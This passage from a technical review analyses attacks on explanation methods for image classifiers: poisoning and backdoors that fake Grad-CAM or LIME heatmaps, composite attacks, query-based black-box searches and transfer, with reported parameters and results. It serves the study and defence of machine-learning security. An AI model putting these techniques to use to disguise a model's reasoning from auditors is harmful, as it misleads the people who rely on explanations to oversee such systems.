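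Poisoning worked better against black-box explanation methods, which use only a model's outputs. Hegde and colleagues built the Makrut attacks by manipulating models, and Noppel reports that poisoned data alone could also produce them. The added training examples resembled the altered inputs that LIME uses. The attacks also worked when the researchers changed how LIME divided or altered the images. With slight adaptations, they worked against RISE, another black-box method.

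The difference between the two results makes sense because training labels directly affect a model's outputs, which LIME uses. Labels have a much less direct effect on gradients, which depend on how the output changes around an input. But the two attacks also used different methods, so the explanation method may not be the only reason for the difference.

Noppel still describes poisoning as "largely unexplored" for attacks on explanations and calls its relevance an open question. His assessment is more plausible for gradient-based explanations than for LIME, given what he reports later in the dissertation.

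A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant what to change to be approved, and this advice depends on the trained model's boundary between approval and rejection. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) examines how poisoned data affects such explanations.

### Attacks that act at two points

Noppel and Wressnegger presented their composite attacks, which combine poisoned training data with altered inputs, at a workshop in May 2025. In their earlier backdoors, the attacker had to choose both the wrong class and the false explanation when building the model. A composite attacker chooses only the wrong class in advance and can pick a different explanation for each image later. This helps because a false heatmap is more convincing if it suits the image.

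The attacks were tested on CIFAR-10 with ResNet20 networks. The attacker copied 1% of the training images, added a small square to each copy as the trigger, and put the copies in the training set with a label of the attacker's choice. The victim then trained the network normally. At evasion time, the attacker put the trigger on an image and changed the remaining pixels by at most 8 of 255 levels.

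Noppel compares composite attacks with three alternatives. In the results below, the attacker wants to change the class but keep the explanation that an unmanipulated network would give for the original image. Distance is the mean squared error from that explanation, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Gradients: sent to chosen class | Gradients: distance | Grad-CAM: sent to chosen class | Grad-CAM: distance |
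|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that ignores the explanation | training data, input | 99.6% | 0.028 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| Altered input only | input | 48.5% | 0.015 | 31.0% | 0.005 |
| Explanation-aware backdoor | model, input | 99.9% | 0.023 | 100% | 0.015 |
| Composite attack | training data, input | 100% | 0.006 | 100% | 0.001 |

An attacker who altered only the input had to use the same small changes to get the chosen class and preserve the explanation, and usually failed to get the class. The low distances in that row may be partly due to these failures, since an explanation should be easier to preserve when the class hasn't changed. In the composite attack, the trigger produced the chosen class, so the other changes could serve mainly to preserve the explanation.

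When the goal was a plain square in the Grad-CAM heatmap, the explanation-aware backdoor came closer than the composite attack, with a distance of 0.047 compared with 0.073. It also hid the trigger better. In the ordinary backdoor, 95% of the trigger's pixels scored above half of the heatmap's scale. A composite attack that tried to move the highlighting to the opposite corner reduced this to 5%, and the explanation-aware backdoor to almost zero.

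The composite attacker can't alter the pixels under the trigger, which probably explains part of this difference. In a separate test on unmanipulated networks, Noppel and Wressnegger left one quarter of each image untouched and tried to produce a square in the heatmap. For Grad-CAM, the error was 0.137 in the untouched quarter and 0.099 in the opposite one. So an attacker who can't change part of an input may have less control over the corresponding part of the explanation.

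The two halves of a composite attack can also fail separately. If a defender filters out the small pixel changes, the explanation may return to normal, but the trigger can still cause the wrong prediction. These results come from small images and one type of network, with three trained networks per comparison, so the percentages could be quite different in other settings.

Baniecki and Biecek's backdoor formulas assume poisoned training data, so they fit composite attacks better than the backdoors they were meant to describe. However, the formulas use x → x′ for every changed input, whether the attacker added a fixed trigger or tailored the changes to the image. They therefore don't show that a composite attacker must still tailor the changes to each input.

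Noppel's table is clearer about what the attacker changes, but its marks can be ambiguous. Composite attacks are marked under both input and dataset because they need both changes. One of Hegde and colleagues' attacks is marked under both dataset and model, although either change is enough. Someone deciding what to protect needs to know which is meant, because blocking one change stops an attack that needs both but not an attack that can use either.

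### Whether control of the system is the strongest capability

In their *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger call system manipulation the "strongest adversarial capability" they consider, and say that this attacker can manipulate any aspect of the system at any point in the pipeline. But their formal definition of a system covers only how it turns an input and a model into a prediction and an explanation, so it leaves out the training data.

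Noppel softened this claim in the dissertation and added in a footnote that system manipulation and data poisoning are not comparable. Neither capability is strictly stronger, because each allows something the other doesn't. Someone who controls a hospital's diagnostic service can overwrite its heatmaps, but can't change the images a supplier uses to train the next version. Someone who publishes poisoned images might get them into that training data without ever having access to the hospital.

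The 2024 claim still holds in the narrower case of a single finished system, where an attacker who can overwrite both outputs can reproduce anything a poisoned model would have returned. Noppel still considers system manipulators rather powerful compared with data poisoners.

He also calls the requirements of composite attacks and explanation-aware backdoors incomparable. An attacker has to control the training procedure to build an explanation-aware backdoor, but afterwards only needs to add a trigger. A composite attacker can leave training to the victim, but has to supply some of the data and later compute changes for each input. Altering only the input demands less than a composite attack because it requires the same kind of control over inputs but no poisoned data.

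## What the attacker must know and how the access levels compare

Noppel classifies attackers who change inputs by their access to the model. Someone who tampers with a hospital's scans is a white-box attacker if they have a copy of the diagnostic network, and a black-box attacker if they see only the labels and heatmaps that the hospital sends back. His tables also use these terms for explanation methods, and other authors use them in a third way.

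### Three meanings of "black-box"

"Black-box" can describe an attacker who can't see inside the model, an explanation method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, or an attack that works on any type of model.

Researchers label the attack in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* differently because they use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe different things. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper call it black-box because their attacker sees only the class scores and the explanation that the system returns. In the 2024 *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger mark it as white-box because all five explanation methods it targets read the model's internals. Baniecki and Biecek list it as black-box in their table, meaning that it can apply to any predictive model. They also call it a "black-box attack" in their text, but there they seem to mean the attacker's access.

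Their table entry is too broad. The search could work on any model that returns scores and heatmaps, but one of the five methods, guided backpropagation, runs backwards through the layers of a neural network, so it can't be computed for a decision tree.

Kuppa and Le-Khac use "black box attacks" in their title to describe the attacker's access, and this is the only one of the three senses in which their attack is black-box. The *SoK* marks it as white-box because it targets gradient-based explanations, and Baniecki and Biecek mark it as specific to neural networks.

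The Makrut attacks by Hegde and colleagues are the reverse case, since they target LIME, a black-box explanation method, but the attacker controls the model it explains. The attacker can make all of the model's explanations uninformative, hide the features that decide an unfair model's predictions, or produce a chosen explanation when a trigger appears.

### Five levels of access

To judge a threat, a defender mainly needs to know what the attacker can see, and "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse for that. The following scale combines the threat models in several of these papers, though none of the authors uses it in this form:

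| Access level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge | the model's design and weights, the explanation method and its settings |
| Model known, explanation method unknown | the model, but only a guess at which method the victim uses |
| Scores and explanations | no view inside the model, but each query returns the class scores and the explanation |
| Labels only | each query returns just the predicted class |
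| No queries | a substitute model, on which the attacker prepares an altered input in the hope that it also works on the real one |

At the input (0.51, 0.50), the function max(3·x1, 3·x2) has the gradient (3, 0), which flips to (0, 3) when x2 overtakes x1. An attacker with full knowledge can tell this from the formula, but an automatic search might still miss it. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Ghorbani and colleagues' search follows the gradient of the explanation. Here the explanation is the function's own gradient, which stays constant until it flips, so the search would have no direction to follow. The attacker would need to search on a smoothed version of the function instead.

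An attacker who knows the model but not the explanation method can't predict how much a move to (0.50, 0.51) will change the explanation, because the move reverses the gradient but barely shifts the SHAP scores.

If the system returns scores and explanations, the attacker can see the flip with one query at each of these inputs. If it returns only scores, the attacker can still run LIME or Kernel SHAP, which need nothing else, or estimate the gradient. Raising x1 by 0.001 increases the output from 1.530 to 1.533, a slope of 3, while raising x2 by the same amount has no effect. Estimating the gradient this way takes one query for the starting point and one for each feature. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single gradient would take more than 150,000 queries.

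An attacker who sees only labels cannot determine what a gradient explanation looks like, no matter how many queries they make. Every input near (0.51, 0.50) gets the same "yes", and with enough queries the attacker can work out where "yes" turns into "no". But a model that outputs 2 for every "yes" and 0 for every "no" would return the same labels, and its gradient would be zero almost everywhere.

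The order of the access levels is only approximate. An attacker with a copy of the model can test any number of images in private but may not know which explanation the victim will see. An attacker who can only query the system sees the real explanations but has to pay for each one or risk detection. A system that shows explanations to its users can hardly hide them from an attacker who poses as a user, but it can limit the number of queries or show a coarse heatmap instead of exact scores.

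### Knowing a model and being able to change it

Baniecki and Biecek mention that Cinà and colleagues treated the attacker's knowledge and capability as separate criteria when they classified poisoning attacks on predictions. Baniecki and Biecek's own list of attacks on explanations records what the attacker changes but not what the attacker knows.

An attacker who can replace a model usually knows the original, but may not need to. The small sine term that distorted the max function's gradient would also distort the gradients of most other functions with gentle slopes, so the attacker doesn't need the original formula. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* describes a similar attack on text classifiers. The attacker combines any existing model with one called FACADE, whose deceptive gradients dominate those of the combined model, while the predictions stay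 close to the original ones.

Someone who poisons data has much less control and may know nothing about the model. In Noppel and Wressnegger's composite attacks, the attacker could plant the trigger without seeing the network. But an attacker who plants an explanation-aware backdoor through data alone, as in the master's thesis, would have to know the victim's training setup almost exactly, because small differences in training could stop the attack.

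The five test attacks also combine knowledge and capability in different ways:

| Attack | Access that the method uses | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues: altered photographs | full knowledge | the input |
| Heo and colleagues: retrained networks | full knowledge | the model |
| Baniecki and colleagues: doctored audit data | scores, or derivatives in the faster version | the data used to compute the plot |
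| Noppel and colleagues: backdoors | full knowledge to build, only the trigger to use | the model, then the input |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani: misleading rules | labels | the explanation |

In all but the first of these attacks, the attacker supplies the model or its explanation and so already has the necessary access. The need for full knowledge is a serious obstacle only for altering photographs, because that attacker may be an outsider who has never seen the network. This may be why research on black-box attackers has concentrated on altered inputs.

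An attacker who can query the model's scores can compute the partial dependence plot themselves. Labels are enough to check how closely the misleading rules imitate the model, but Lakkaraju and Bastani also needed to know which features their audience would accept.

### A chosen heatmap for 50,000 queries

Tamam and colleagues wanted to give an image the explanation of a completely different picture while keeping its class scores. Their attacker minimises

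α·‖g(x′) − g(x_t)‖ + β·‖f(x′) − f(x)‖,

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and x_t the picture whose explanation the attacker wants. The weights α and β balance the two errors. Estimating a slope for each pixel separately would take too many queries, so the attacker tries random changes to the whole image and moves towards the ones that reduce the error.

Tamam and colleagues tested two networks on ImageNet and two on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. For each combination of network and explanation method, they used 100 random pairs of images and allowed 50,000 queries per attack. The predicted class never changed. Plain gradients were the easiest explanations to manipulate. Tamam and colleagues call guided backpropagation the most robust method, but it was among the easiest to manipulate on one of the networks, Inception-v3.

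Between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, the average error in the explanation fell by only a quarter to a third, while the difference between the altered image and the original more than tripled on three of the networks. The final figure for Inception-v3 is almost certainly a misprint. The difference probably grew because the formula has no term that keeps the altered image close to the original. Many runs stopped improving after about 25,000 queries, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed might do better to stop early.

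The remaining errors in the explanations are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the heatmaps. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the final mean squared error was 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. If the scores in each heatmap add up to 1, the average score in a 32 × 32 pixel image is about 0.001, and the typical error per pixel would be about 0.0009, almost as large. In the published examples, the altered and target heatmaps look nearly identical, which is better evidence of success than the error. Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance did not always make an attack more convincing.

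They consider the assumed access realistic because deployed systems increasingly return explanations. The number of queries is less realistic, since an operator who logs traffic might well notice 50,000 slightly different versions of one picture.

### One picture blended into another

The eXIAA attack of November 2025 avoids this long search. Pesce and colleagues contrast it with earlier attacks that needed access to the model, although Tamam and colleagues had already described an attack without such access three years earlier. eXIAA is much simpler, but the attacker can't choose the resulting explanation.

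The attacker takes a picture from the class that the network considers second most likely for the original image, such as a cat if the original shows a dog. The attacker then takes the parts of this picture that matter most to the network and blends them faintly into the original. "Single step" refers only to the blending. The attacker still has to query the network's scores for candidate pictures to find one that it classifies with high confidence, and needs an explanation of that picture.

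Pesce and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures from 500 classes and compared the results with random noise. They added up the absolute changes in the explanation scores and divided by the total of the original scores. By this measure, identical explanations differ by 0%, and the max function's flip from (3, 0) to (0, 3) is a change of 200%. The table gives the results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, when the second picture had a weight of 6% in the blended values:

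| Share of important values blended in | ResNet-18: attack | ResNet-18: noise | ViT-B16: attack | ViT-B16: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.8% | 21.8% | 45.4% | 21.6% |
| 5% | 39.8% | 41.2% | 87.1% | 43.0% |
| 10% | 52.8% | 49.9% | 109.3% | 56.3% |
| 20% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 129.3% | 68.7% |
| 80% | 87.7% | 72.1% | 156.9% | 89.4% |

On ViT-B16, the attack clearly did better than noise. On ResNet-18, it did worse than noise at every blending weight tested when the attacker blended in 1% or 5% of the values, which is also when a person is least likely to notice the change. For plain saliency maps, however, the attack had a small lead on ResNet-18 even at 1%. Pesce and colleagues' statement that the attack significantly outperforms noise is therefore too broad.

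Noise also left the images closer to the originals and changed the network's confidence less than the attack did. At the blending weight in the table, the attack changed ResNet-18's confidence by 0.75 to 5.63 percentage points on average, compared with 0.31 to 2.50 for noise.

Adding random noise requires no knowledge of the model and no queries. An attacker who only wants a different explanation may therefore need almost no access for some networks, as Ghorbani and colleagues' tests with random noise suggested. This makes a high rate of changed explanations weak evidence that an untargeted black-box attack works, unless the rate is compared with the rate for noise. An attacker who wants a particular explanation needs much more feedback.

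*An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods* (Williams, 2025) tries to make the search more efficient by placing semi-transparent coloured circles on the image. A circle needs only about seven numbers for its position, size, colour and transparency, so the attacker has far fewer values to adjust than with individual pixels. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on medical and natural images.

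### Transfer between models and explanation methods

An attacker who can't query the system has to prepare the altered input on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target. Tamam and colleagues suggest this as future work and call it "fully black-box", since their own attack depends on feedback from the target model.

A substitute can predict well but be useless for attacking explanations. Near (0.51, 0.50), the function 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 gives almost the same output as max(3·x1, 3·x2) (1.515 instead of 1.53) and the same "yes". But its gradient is (1.5, 1.5) everywhere, so an attacker who relied on it would conclude that no input could change the explanation. The smoothed version of the max function would be a better substitute, because its gradient shifts from one feature to the other at the right place. If the attacker could query the system beforehand, the system's explanations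 would help them build such a copy, as in model extraction.

The eXIAA attack might be a good candidate for transfer, because an attacker could use a substitute model to choose the second picture and its important parts. Pesce and colleagues used the attacked network's own scores and explanations for this choice, so their results don't show how well a substitute would work.

Whether an attack transfers between explanation methods matters to an attacker who knows the model but not which explanation method the victim uses. The results so far are mixed. Some of Heo and colleagues' attacks carried over to other methods, but Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger's backdoors usually did not. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* describes a more general attack, Tamp-X, in which Hassan and colleagues manipulated the internal activations of text classifiers. This distorted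 the explanations from integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and the black-box methods LIME and SHAP.

Defenders can make this kind of transfer harder. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Wang and colleagues trained networks to give similar explanations for nearby inputs, and attacks on one gradient-based method were then less likely to fool the others.
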